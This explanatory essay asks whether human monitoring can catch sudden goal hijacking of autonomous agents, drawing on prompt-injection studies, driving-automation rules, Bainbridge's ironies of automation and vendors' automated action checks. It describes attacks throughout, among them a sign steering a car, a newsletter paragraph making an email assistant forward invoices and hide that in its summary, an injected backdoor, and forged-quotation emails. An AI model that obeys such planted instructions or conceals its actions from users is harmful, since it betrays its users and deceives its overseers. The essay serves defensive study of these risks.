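# Is human monitoring a realistic backstop against sudden goal hijacking in autonomous agents?

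## What goal hijacking is and what a human monitor is asked to do

Goal hijacking is an attack that makes an autonomous agent pursue the attacker's goal instead of its user's. An autonomous agent is software that acts on a person's behalf without waiting for an instruction at each step. It may steer a car, send email or change a program's code. A person supervising the agent may serve as a backstop, the last safeguard, which must work when earlier ones have failed.

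Two invented cases show what a human monitor would face. In the first, a driver lets her car steer and control its speed on a road past a building site, where someone has propped up a roadside board reading "turn left". The car's software, which uses a language model to help interpret camera images, treats the board as an instruction and turns towards a closed lane. In the second, a man asks his email assistant to summarise the morning's messages. One looks like a newsletter but contains a paragraph telling the assistant to forward the latest invoices to an outside address and leave this message out of the summary. The assistant does both, then gives him a neat summary of the other messages.

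The car example has a real precedent. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used text on signs to change the decisions of a real robotic vehicle. Both cases are examples of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material an agent reads or sees, such as a web page, an email or a road sign, and the agent follows them as commands. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also calls this "agent hijacking" in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), a list of risks from a software security organisation, lists "Agent Goal Hijack" first.

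### Why an agent takes data for instructions

A language model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any emails or pages the agent has fetched as one stretch of text, and uses all of it to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with an old weakness in databases. Attackers typed commands into form fields meant for data, and the database ran them. Engineers fixed this with parameterised queries, which set the command in advance so that the database treats everything else as data. A language model doesn't separate instructions from data in this way. If a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the screening software to approve the application, the software may well do so. David C concludes that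 this weakness may never be fully fixed, and that designers should limit the damage it can cause.

Developers can label the boundary between instructions and data, for instance by wrapping an email in markers that identify it as untrusted. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such labels useful but not a hard security boundary, because the model processes them as more text. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes how the model represents the text. Every token enters a model as a list of numbers, and *ASIDE* rotates those lists for all tokens that belong to data, so the same word is represented differently in an instruction than in a document. The resulting models resisted injection tests better without losing performance. This makes a hijack less likely but still possible.

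Researchers also disagree about whether "instructions hidden in data" describes the problem properly. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The email contains no illicit command, so whether it is an attack depends on whether the approval exists. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote pairs of emails that differed in a single clause, with one version claiming an authority the user had not given, and ran two commercial-grade injection detectors on them. The detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. A human reader would probably be in much the same position unless she checked the claim elsewhere.

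An agent's aim can change abruptly. It chooses each action from the text in front of it, so one new message can redirect its next step, with no gradual drift beforehand for a monitor to notice. The agent still uses the same tools at the same speed and in the same tone. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition to attack 13 models, in which the harmful act always lay close to the user's task. In one scenario, an assistant sorting email had to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from its summary. In another, a coding agent fixing a bug had to insert a backdoor for the attacker. In nearly all the scenarios, the attack also had to leave no clue in the agent's final reply. Participants made about 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates from 0.5% for the most resistant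 model to 8.5% for the least. Because the attackers knew the preceding conversation and the exact action they had to trigger, these rates are an upper bound for one-step attacks on models of that generation, not an estimate of how often hijacks happen in ordinary use.

Most agents log every action they take. Dziemian and colleagues consider these logs too long and complex for users to inspect effectively, so people read the final reply instead.

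### What Level 2 and Level 3 ask of a driver

The supervisor's job is older and better defined in cars. SAE International, an engineering association, grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (complete). At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. *Levels of Automation*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes this arrangement as "You drive, you monitor." At Level 3, the car drives itself under set conditions, such as congestion on a motorway, and the driver may look away but must take over when asked. *Level 3 Automated Driving*, from the US industry's trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, gives texting, reading and watching a video as examples of what a Level 3 feature might allow.

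A takeover request is an alert for the driver to resume control. Takeover time is the time from that alert, or from the critical event if there is no alert, until the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button.

For hijacking, the important difference between the levels is who has to notice that something is wrong. *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* (2021) quotes SAE's standard as expecting the Level 2 driver to "supervise the driving automation system" and the Level 3 driver to be "receptive" to requests. But a car that has mistaken a roadside board for a valid order has detected no fault, so nothing would trigger a request. A Level 3 driver watching a video would stop the car only if the turn itself made him look up. Human monitoring as a backstop against hijacking therefore has to mean something like the Level 2 duty.

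SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) states that its roles describe what people are expected to do under the system's design, so a driver who stops watching still has the role of driver while neglecting it. Regulators have begun to require checks on the driver as well. A mandatory Chinese standard, due to take effect on 1 July 2027, requires Level 3 systems to monitor whether the driver is able to take over, according to 蔺 (2026), in *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测*. Such a check helps when the system issues a takeover request, but much less when it never issues one.

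### Three forms of supervision

Writers on software agents have not settled on a single scale like SAE's, but most of their schemes include three activities: watching the agent continuously, approving actions before they run, and reviewing results afterwards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists them as on-the-loop monitoring, in-the-loop approval checkpoints and batch review. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) calls watching synchronous oversight and later review asynchronous oversight. It adds an "anticipatory" kind, in which people limit beforehand what the agent may do. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found software developers doing this too, by restricting an agent's settings and drafting plans with it before it started. Such limits can contain a hijack, but they are part of the design and do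 not depend on anyone noticing it.

The Level 2 driver watches continuously. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that watching a software agent this way takes away the benefit of using one, because people hand work to an agent so that they can stop attending to it.

Approval prompts ask a person to allow or refuse an agent's next action before it runs. The Singapore Consensus considers it impossible for people to approve every action when agents carry out long chains of them, so somebody must choose which actions need a prompt. The content of the prompt matters as much. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a user who approves a general plan cannot catch an error in the details of one step. In the office example, a prompt reading "Summarise inbox and file messages?" would give the man nothing to object to. The same work describes a request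 made only after the agent has done something irreversible as "notification rather than control".

Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards requires the least attention and works when a person can undo them. A deleted file may be restored from a backup, but review can't retrieve invoices already sent to a stranger. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a person is not a meaningful control if they arrive after the change that matters or have the wrong evidence. For irreversible actions, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) says that people need a way to intervene in real time, such as a confirmation prompt.

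### Four steps and a time budget

Whichever form the supervision takes, the person has to notice that something has changed, understand what it means, decide what to do and act. *PADA-AD Test*, a standardised procedure for testing driver takeovers, similarly describes the Level 2 task as detecting an unannounced failure alone, deciding to take over at once and intervening adequately. At the building site, the driver feels the wheel turn, realises that the lane ahead is closed, chooses to brake and moves her foot. The man in the office might spot an unfamiliar address in his sent mail, realise that he never asked for that message, decide to stop the assistant and cut off its access.

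Each of these steps can fail. People get worse at noticing rare events the longer they watch, an effect called the vigilance decrement. Understanding depends on situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, grasping what it means and anticipating what comes next. When the decision is a response to a prompt, it can suffer from approval fatigue, the habit of approving requests with little scrutiny after many harmless ones. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a related shift in attitude. Someone who receives an unexpected email asks whether it is safe, but someone who has delegated a task mostly asks whether it is done.

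The monitor succeeds only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time budget.

The time budget is the time between the first sign of trouble and the moment when harm can no longer be prevented. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) applies a version of this condition to a car drifting out of its lane. It calculates the time left for steering back by subtracting the driver's reaction time from the time the car would take to reach the edge of the road if nobody intervened. In one simulated failure, the car would leave the road after 4.7 seconds, so a driver who takes over after 2 seconds has 2.7 seconds left, while a driver who needs 5 seconds takes over too late. Takeover time alone does not show whether the driver can keep the car on the road, because it ends when the driver's first movement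 begins, before the car is back under control.

A monitor who never notices the problem fails however much time there is to act. When the assistant marks a contract deadline as read, the user may have a week in which opening the mailbox would put everything right, but the summary looks complete and gives him no reason to open it. With the stolen invoices, he has perhaps a second or two, so a careful review that evening comes too late even if he understands exactly what happened. An approval prompt that appears before the action runs draws his attention to it and makes the agent wait. He still has to understand that this particular request is wrong.

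### Announced, accidental and adversarial failures

Automation can fail a person in three ways. In an announced handover, the system detects that it has reached a limit and sends a takeover request. In an accidental silent failure, the system malfunctions or misreads the scene and does the wrong thing without giving an alert. Mole and colleagues cite the 2016 crash of a Tesla that failed to identify a truck. Hijacking produces an adversarial silent failure, in which someone has deliberately chosen the wrong action, and perhaps its timing, to look normal.

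Most driving experiments study announced handovers. Mole and colleagues found very few studies, as of 2020, of how drivers steer after a failure with no alert, and those studies covered accidental faults, such as a car starting to follow the wrong road marking. Applying either kind of result to an attack is an inference, and it is safer to infer that drivers would miss an attack than that they would catch one. If drivers miss faults that nobody has tried to hide, there is little reason to expect them to do better when someone has, whereas a quick response to an obvious drift is little evidence that they would notice a disguised attack. Someone monitoring a car does have one advantage over someone monitoring an email agent, because an attacker may be able to make a left turn look reasonable but cannot keep the driver from seeing and feeling the car turn.

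### Misses, false alarms and base rates

A monitor can err by letting a wrong action through (a miss) or by stopping a harmless one (a false alarm). The catch rate is the share of wrong or dangerous actions that the monitor stops. The usefulness of a catch rate depends on the base rate, which is the share of all actions that are wrong.

Suppose an assistant takes 10,000 actions in a month and an attacker causes 10 of them, a base rate of 0.1%. Its supervisor stops 8 of the 10, so her catch rate is 80% and she has 2 misses. She also stops 2% of the harmless actions, which produces about 200 false alarms. Only about one in 26 of her 208 interventions was necessary. This gives her a strong incentive to become less strict, but she will miss more attacks each time she does.

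Now suppose the attacker is behind 1,000 of the 10,000 actions and the supervisor's skill is unchanged. She stops 800 attacks and 180 harmless actions, so about four out of five of her interventions are right. Experiments tend to resemble this second month, since researchers cannot wait weeks for a rare event. Mole and colleagues put a steering fault of some size, often a negligible one, into every 15-second trial. Their participants knew their job was to watch for trouble and encountered it repeatedly, which gave them much more help than a commuter or an office worker would get.

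## The case for relying on a human monitor

Rare attacks and false alarms make monitoring hard, but lawmakers and companies still give people the job of stopping an AI system that goes wrong. Their rules reflect different expectations of what these people can do.

### What the rules expect

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the human-oversight rule in the EU's AI Act, requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Whether a system is legally high-risk depends on its use or its role in a regulated product, so an ordinary email assistant may fall outside the rule. This oversight is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that persist despite the Act's other requirements, which makes the overseer something close to a backstop.

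The Act requires that overseers be able to notice anomalies, interpret the system's output correctly, override it, and bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar means. The design must also help them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's output. The drafters therefore knew of a serious objection to human oversight when they required it. They relied on awareness to address it, although a person can know about the bias and still give in to it.

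These duties do not apply yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the original start date as 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved it to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The European Union's reasons included the late arrival of technical standards. Most systems on the market by those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

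Article 14 does not apply directly to cars. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, only certain provisions of the Act do, and the amended list omits human oversight. The main international rules for cars come from the United Nations, whose *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers Level 2 systems. It requires drivers to keep watching and manufacturers to keep the car's actions controllable, even after a failure, allowing for the driver's reaction time. The car checks for hands on the wheel or eyes on the road, warns a driver who seems disengaged, and stops if the warnings have no effect. The regulation acknowledges that these checks cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement", such as when a driver faces the road but is thinking about something else. It also states that drivers will trust a system more and supervise it less as it gets better. Even so, where a car might not comply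 with every country's traffic rules, the regulation assumes that the driver's continued involvement will compensate, without offering any measurement to support this.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires much less of a Level 3 driver. The car must manage all situations, including its own failures. It checks that the driver is belted, in the seat and available, which means showing at least two signs, such as a blink or a deliberate head movement, within the past 30 seconds. When it needs the driver to take over, it issues a request and strengthens the alert within 4 seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins to stop, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request began. The driver may override the car at any time but has no duty to watch for a hijack that the car has missed.

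For software agents, companies have written most of the guidance. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) names three properties that are dangerous together: an agent can process untrustworthy inputs, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three in one session should not run autonomously and needs supervision, through human approval "or another reliable means of validation". The office assistant with the invoices has all three properties, and one of Meta's remedies would be to have a person check each draft before it goes to an unfamiliar address. The rule is useful partly because the agent's configuration triggers the check, so the assistant would have to wait for approval even if it had detected nothing wrong.

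Anthropic still gives people a role in monitoring its coding agent, Claude Code, though it has moved away from asking them to approve every action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated check would review actions by default on most plans, after tests in which it stopped more dangerous commands than human reviewers did. In October the company extended this to most of its Claude apps. OpenAI's rival agent, Codex, also has an "Auto-review" mode. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. The check is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command himself. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the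 systems that customers use.

### People and models have different weaknesses

A language model can take a sentence in a newsletter as a command. A person reading the same sentence may be puzzled by it, but feels no pull to carry it out. If people and models make different mistakes, an attacker has to get past both:

chance of harm = chance that the attack hijacks the agent × chance that the person misses the hijack.

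Suppose 5% of attacks hijack an agent and its supervisor misses 20% of those. Then only 1% of attacks cause harm. But the 20% must be measured on attacks that have already fooled the agent, which are likely to be the more convincing ones. If the supervisor misses 80% of them, 4% of attacks cause harm.

There is good evidence that models share weaknesses. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had one model write and rewrite emails until an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent a message its user had not authorised. This worked in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the emails before rewriting. The best of these emails, unchanged, succeeded 63.3% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 92.6% against Gemini 3 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues also found attack strategies that carried over between model families and worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios. A second model assigned to check the first might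 therefore fail on the same message, though these experiments tested models as agents, and a model instructed to act as a checker could do better. A human monitor at least doesn't share whatever flaws come from the way models process text.

How far this helps depends on the attack. A line telling the assistant to ignore its previous instructions would look absurd to almost anyone, but the rewritten emails contained no such line. Their most common trick was to quote a forged earlier message from the user further down the thread, which could deceive a human secretary too. The argument holds only if people catch a large share of the hijacks that agents have already fallen for, including those that rely on a plausible lie.

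### The user knows what he wanted

The second argument for a human monitor is that the user knows what he asked for, whereas the agent has to infer it. A forged quotation of the user is therefore much less likely to fool him. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the central risk as an agent taking consequential actions "outside the intended scope of its deployment". Users rarely write that scope down in full.

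Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested agents in 300 scenarios where a user let the agent handle one kind of request from a particular sender, who then asked for something else. With no earlier requests to go on, three leading models carried out between 30% and 36% of these out-of-scope requests. After the models had seen some legitimate requests, the rate fell to 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only to about 24% for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro. In another test, where the same email thread contained an authorised request and an unauthorised one, GPT-5.2 sent the unauthorised message in 65% of cases. When the user had stated that external messages needed his approval, the rate dropped to 12%, and two other models stopped making the mistake altogether.

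So users have important information that agents lack. The same result shows that a user can give the agent some of it in advance, in one clear sentence and without any monitoring. Monitoring then adds only the information the user didn't think to mention.

He can use that knowledge only if he wanted something definite and can see the action in enough detail to compare it with what he wanted. The man in the office knows that he never meant to send his invoices to a stranger, but a developer who asked for a bug fix may have no opinion on whether it requires a particular command. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes and 3% of its requests to take a single action. This is consistent with people having firmer views about plans, though they may also reject fewer single actions because most are harmless. A driver is somewhere in between. She knows her destination,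 but beside a building site she could easily mistake an unexpected left turn for a diversion.

### Machine defences may never be complete

Agents need a human monitor for prompt injection only if software can't block every attack. Meta calls prompt injection a "fundamental, unsolved weakness" of language models. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove that, under a stated condition, any rule for deciding when to act will either obey some attackers or refuse some honest requests.

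The argument starts from what an agent can observe. Some of this information is verified, such as a sender's identity confirmed by a cryptographic signature. The rest is unverified, such as a claim that an important client has been waiting since Monday and that the company may lose the account unless someone confirms a meeting today.

Now imagine two situations. In one, the client is real and confirming the meeting is the right thing to do. In the other, an attacker has invented the client and confirming is wrong. The email is identical in both, and nothing the agent has verified contradicts it. Since the agent sees the same thing each time, it must confirm with the same probability, p, in both situations. Its two possible errors are then tied together:

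chance of obeying the attacker + chance of refusing the honest request = p + (1 − p) = 1.

An agent that confirms 30% of the time obeys 30% of such attacks and refuses 70% of the matching honest requests. The two error rates always add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more. An agent that always makes the same choice gets one of the two situations wrong every time. Better training can change how often the agent confirms, but it cannot reduce this total.

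The proof applies only if such a pair of situations exists. It does not establish that every deployment has one, or how common they are. That depends on what the agent can verify and what the attacker can control. Extra evidence removes the problem for a given pair, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian name three sources of it: cryptographic proof of who sent a message, checks against outside records, and consulting the user. They expect no set of checks to cover everything an attacker could invent, so they expect fully autonomous agents to face the trade-off increasingly often.

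When the agent consults the user, the user becomes the human monitor, but the proof applies to him as well. If he sees only the email that the agent saw, he is choosing a value of p just as the agent did. He escapes the trade-off only if he knows something more, perhaps that he has no such client, or finds out more, perhaps with a phone call. The case for a human monitor therefore requires people to use their extra knowledge when a request arrives, to check when they have none, and to catch a worthwhile share of the attacks that machine defences miss. Proving that software will miss some attacks does not prove that a person will catch them, and an incomplete defence can still be better than a tired person.

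### Someone has to be answerable

A person can explain a decision, pay damages or lose a licence, and a software agent can do none of these. Supporters of human oversight conclude that a person should be accountable for any action with serious consequences. UN and EU rules both reflect this idea. The UN rule for Level 2 driving systems leaves responsibility with the driver however much of the steering the car does. The European Commission text generally forbids acting on a match from remote biometric identification, which uses AI to recognise people at a distance, until two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately confirmed it.

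Holding people responsible could also improve monitoring, since people who expect to be blamed have a reason to pay attention. But a legal rule can't settle whether that is enough to keep them alert through months of uneventful supervision, which depends on how people behave.

The argument is weakest when the responsible person had no real chance to act. If the car at the building site turned faster than any ordinary driver could have understood and corrected, holding her liable would give an injured road worker someone to sue, but it would be unfair to her and would leave the next car just as dangerous. Accountability supports human monitoring as a backstop only if a typical monitor, with the time and information the system provides, could have prevented the harm. If not, there may still be good reason to hold someone accountable, but the manufacturer, or the employer who gave the agent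 its permissions, may be a better choice.

### Software can wait

Unlike a moving car, most software agents can wait for a person to make a decision. An approval prompt can hold an email as a draft for as long as the person needs. A car at 100 km/h covers almost 28 metres every second, and even stopping takes time and can create a new danger. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian told their email assistant to send messages without asking the user, so their 96.7% success rate applies to an agent that did not wait for approval.

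Some cars also use approval prompts. Under the United Nations rule for Level 2, some systems propose a manoeuvre such as a lane change and may not begin it until the driver confirms. This would help against a hijack only if the car's software still classified the attacker's turn as a manoeuvre that needed confirmation. Approval prompts in an office have the same weakness, because a hijacked agent could treat an action as already approved. The safest arrangement is for separate software to enforce the pause.

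Pausing also has drawbacks. Meta expects human approval to work poorly for some valuable uses, such as agents running in the background, because the interruptions would be disruptive or ineffective. Halting partway through a task can also do damage, for example by leaving a database half updated. But the case for pausing depends mostly on how people use the extra time. A prompt may wait for hours and still get only a glance, and Meta warns of users "blindly confirming" a warning. The pause works as a backstop only if people read the request, recognise the unusual one among many ordinary ones, and refuse it even though refusing delays their work.

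## The case against, and the case for using people only at chosen moments

Critics of human monitoring doubt that people will read a request, see what is wrong with it and refuse. Some conclude that a person can't serve as the backstop. Others would keep people for a few important decisions and leave monitoring to software. Both groups draw on an argument first made about process plants, long before language models.

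### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined industrial plants and aircraft cockpits where computers ran normal operations and a person stood by for abnormal ones. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, mainly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

Operators stop practising when a machine does the routine work. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new setting in a few smooth steps, while a novice overshoots and swings back and forth around the target. An expert who has only watched for a long time may become a novice again. Knowledge fades too, since people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills.

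The operator also loses track of what the process is doing. Manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to step in at once has no time to do this and must decide with very little information.

Operators also have little reason to keep watching, because the better the machine is, the less often they find anything. Bainbridge cites laboratory work in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for long when almost nothing happened. Making operators log the readings doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators can rely on an alarm instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken.

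When the machine fails, the operator usually has to take unusual actions, so he needs more skill than average at a time when he is out of practice. Bainbridge also describes a problem that practice would not solve. Companies install a computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, so a person can't check its decisions in real time. He can only judge whether they seem acceptable, and if the company bought the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is hard to see why his judgement should be relied on here.

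This argument applies fairly well to the driver at the building site, though she may still drive by hand on other roads. It applies less well to the man with the email assistant, who needs no delicate skill to reject a message and knows what he wanted more reliably than the software can infer it. But after a year of reading summaries, he may no longer know which clients write to him or what they usually ask for. An alarm is also less useful against an attacker than against a fault. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", but an attacker wants the failure to go unnoticed. In a plant, an alarm can sound when a reading leaves its normal range, whereas sending an email is normal for an email assistant.

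She still saw a role for human operators. If a failure unfolds within a few seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, and she thought the plant should not be built if such a response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. With several minutes, an operator could work out what was happening and shut the process down by hand. She wrote that people can be "impressive problem solvers" when they are not under time pressure.

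*The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticises human factors research for treating variability in human performance as a liability, when few of the field's own remedies would work without that variability. This is a reason to keep adaptable people somewhere in the system, but it doesn't make them more likely to notice a hijack.

### Why Google dropped the human fallback

Google's self-driving car project, now Waymo, ran into Bainbridge's problem in autumn 2012. Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) reports that employees from outside the project volunteered to use its Lexus cars for the freeway part of their commute. The project told them to pay attention 100% of the time, and they signed forms promising to do so, knowing that a camera was filming them. One volunteer still turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop to charge his phone. The project's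 explanation was that people trust technology very quickly once they see it work.

Videos of Google's 2013 autopilot tests showed people napping and putting on makeup, according to the Reuters report *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (Dave, 2017). Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, said that such drivers struggled to take over because they had "lost contextual awareness". He said the company decided within a couple of days of the napping incident to develop only cars that needed no human intervention. It had considered features to keep drivers engaged, but suspected that holding the attention of bored or tired people was as hard as getting a car to drive itself.

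Neither account says how many volunteers there were or how often they looked away, and a company developing driverless cars benefits from telling this story. Waymo's other motive was to carry people who cannot drive. Still, volunteers who had signed a promise and knew about the camera should have been more careful than ordinary commuters. Cars that meet the UN's Level 2 rule now warn drivers who look away, which may work better than a signed promise.

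A driverless car still needs a backstop, because nobody is at the wheel to correct it if a roadside board hijacks it. In 2017, Waymo's passengers could press a button to have the car pull over at its next opportunity, but that would be too late to prevent a sudden turn into a closed lane. Anyone who gives up on human monitoring therefore has to show that some other safeguard will catch the hijack.

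### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human operator may take the blame when an automated system fails, even if they had little control over it. The term compares the operator to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps. Newspapers blamed human error and gave much less coverage to the control room's design. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber's software failed to recognise her, and running it disabled the Volvo's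 own automatic braking. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver.

Certification can build this in. Elish explains that an aircraft's autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take control. If the handover then goes badly, only the pilot can officially have failed. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors and control passed to the crew, two of whom had spent most of their careers in highly automated Airbus planes. They held the nose up when they needed to lower it, and a little over four minutes later the plane hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

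These operators were not all helpless. Elish herself thinks the Air France pilots should have had the time and knowledge to recover, and Uber's driver may have been streaming a television programme. Operators also don't always get the blame. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the blame fell on its manufacturer. Elish is also writing about public blame rather than legal liability.

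Her argument therefore leaves open whether people can catch a hijack, but it weakens the claim that accountability makes systems safer. A manufacturer has less reason to improve the design if it can expect the monitor to take the blame. If the man in the office approves a prompt reading "Summarise inbox and file messages?" and loses his invoices, the log will show that he clicked "yes", although someone else wrote the prompt.

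### Why Anthropic replaced routine prompts

Anthropic made an automated check the default in Claude Code in August 2026. Its main argument was that people had stopped reading the approval prompts, and it suspected that many were approving commands by reflex. Users rejected 3% of commands, but this is weak evidence of reflexive approval. Most of the commands were harmless, so a careful reviewer would also have approved nearly all of them.

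Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. About 62% had either used a mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. So for many people, the realistic alternative to an automated check was no check.

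Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the replacement works. A separate model checks potentially harmful actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous. It also doesn't receive the files and web pages the agent has read, so instructions planted there can't reach it directly. If a planted instruction makes the agent send passwords to an outside address, the model's input includes that action but no request for it from the user.

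In an early test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, this check let 17% through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but misinterpreted something the user had said as permission. Anthropic conceded that switching to the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

Anthropic also gains commercially from fewer interruptions, so it would have good reason to drop the prompts even if the automated check were no safer than relying on users. It reports that business customers using the check produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code), and it promotes the mode as a way to leave Claude working for hours. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes Anthropic's February statement that Claude Code's revenue was running at more than $2.5 billion a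 year.

Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, give the same rationale for a similar check in Cursor, a rival coding tool, but Cursor has the same incentive. Willison agreed in August that constantly asking people to approve actions doesn't keep them safe. But he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on prompt injection, and preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. That approach doesn't depend on the user paying attention or the check being accurate.

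### Asking rarely, with time and evidence

Even if routine prompts fail, asking people about the few actions that matter most may still work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues that oversight requires being able to intervene when it matters, and opposes rules that make people approve every action. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and highly experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (continuous stretches of work), compared with 5% for new users.

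Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more skeptical, noting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Their reasons for intervening matter more than how often they do it. The most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Suspicion of an attack does not appear among the common reasons. People do steer their agents, but spotting a hijacked one takes a different skill.

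The same research better supports asking for approval only rarely. Claude classified nearly a million sampled actions, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, an assistant that takes 10,000 actions a month would need to ask for approval about 80 times, or two or three times a day, and a person could plausibly read that many requests. But almost half the sampled actions were in software engineering, where people can often undo a change. An email assistant would have to ask more often, because sending a message is usually irreversible.

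The content of the prompt also matters. Li and colleagues, who found that few of their 303 participants noticed an agent deceiving them, call for "calibrated friction", meaning warnings that interrupt the user, are easy to check and show where the information came from. In the office, such a warning would hold the email, point out the unfamiliar address and display the newsletter paragraph that led to it. The man could then see in seconds that sending the email wasn't his idea. Building this would take some work because a language model produces no clear record of which sentence caused which action.

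*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reaches a stricter conclusion for cars. In test-track experiments by Volvo researchers, some drivers crashed while looking straight at the obstacle. The paper concludes that a car should either not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that it needs an active driver, who leads and shares control. This rules out a car that needs no help for long stretches but still depends on the driver to rescue it. An active driver is busy all the time, so the advice to ask people rarely suits software that can wait and does not transfer easily to a moving car.

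Asking rarely also means that something has to choose the moments:

catch rate = share of hijacks that produce a prompt × share of those prompts that the person refuses.

Suppose an automated check flags 90% of hijacks and the user refuses 70% of those. Together they stop 63%, whereas blocking every flagged action would have stopped 90%. The user helps by letting harmless actions through, but some security is lost. The user has a bigger role under a fixed rule, such as holding every email to a new address, because the rule catches legitimate and malicious messages alike and the user has to tell them apart using their own knowledge.

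Letting the agent decide when to involve a person would be risky. Claude Code stops to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but an agent that has mistaken a forged instruction for its user's may see nothing unclear to ask about.

### Where the three views part

Supporters of human monitoring, those who would abandon it and those who would save it for chosen moments disagree mainly about five things.

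- Is there time? Monitoring can work on the road only if a driver can correct a wrong turn within the time budget. If she can't, a well-designed prompt won't rescue her, because the car keeps moving while she reads it.
- Is the wrong action recognisable? Supporters rely on the user knowing what he wanted. Their opponents expect a competent attacker to choose something he might have wanted.
- Does attention last? Much of Bainbridge's argument depends on the answer being no. People who favour chosen moments can agree with her, since they don't ask anyone to watch for hours, but they still need the user to read the fiftieth prompt as carefully as the first.
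- Does pausing help? A pause removes the time pressure that Bainbridge blamed for poor decisions. It achieves nothing if people approve within a second because they want to get on with their work.
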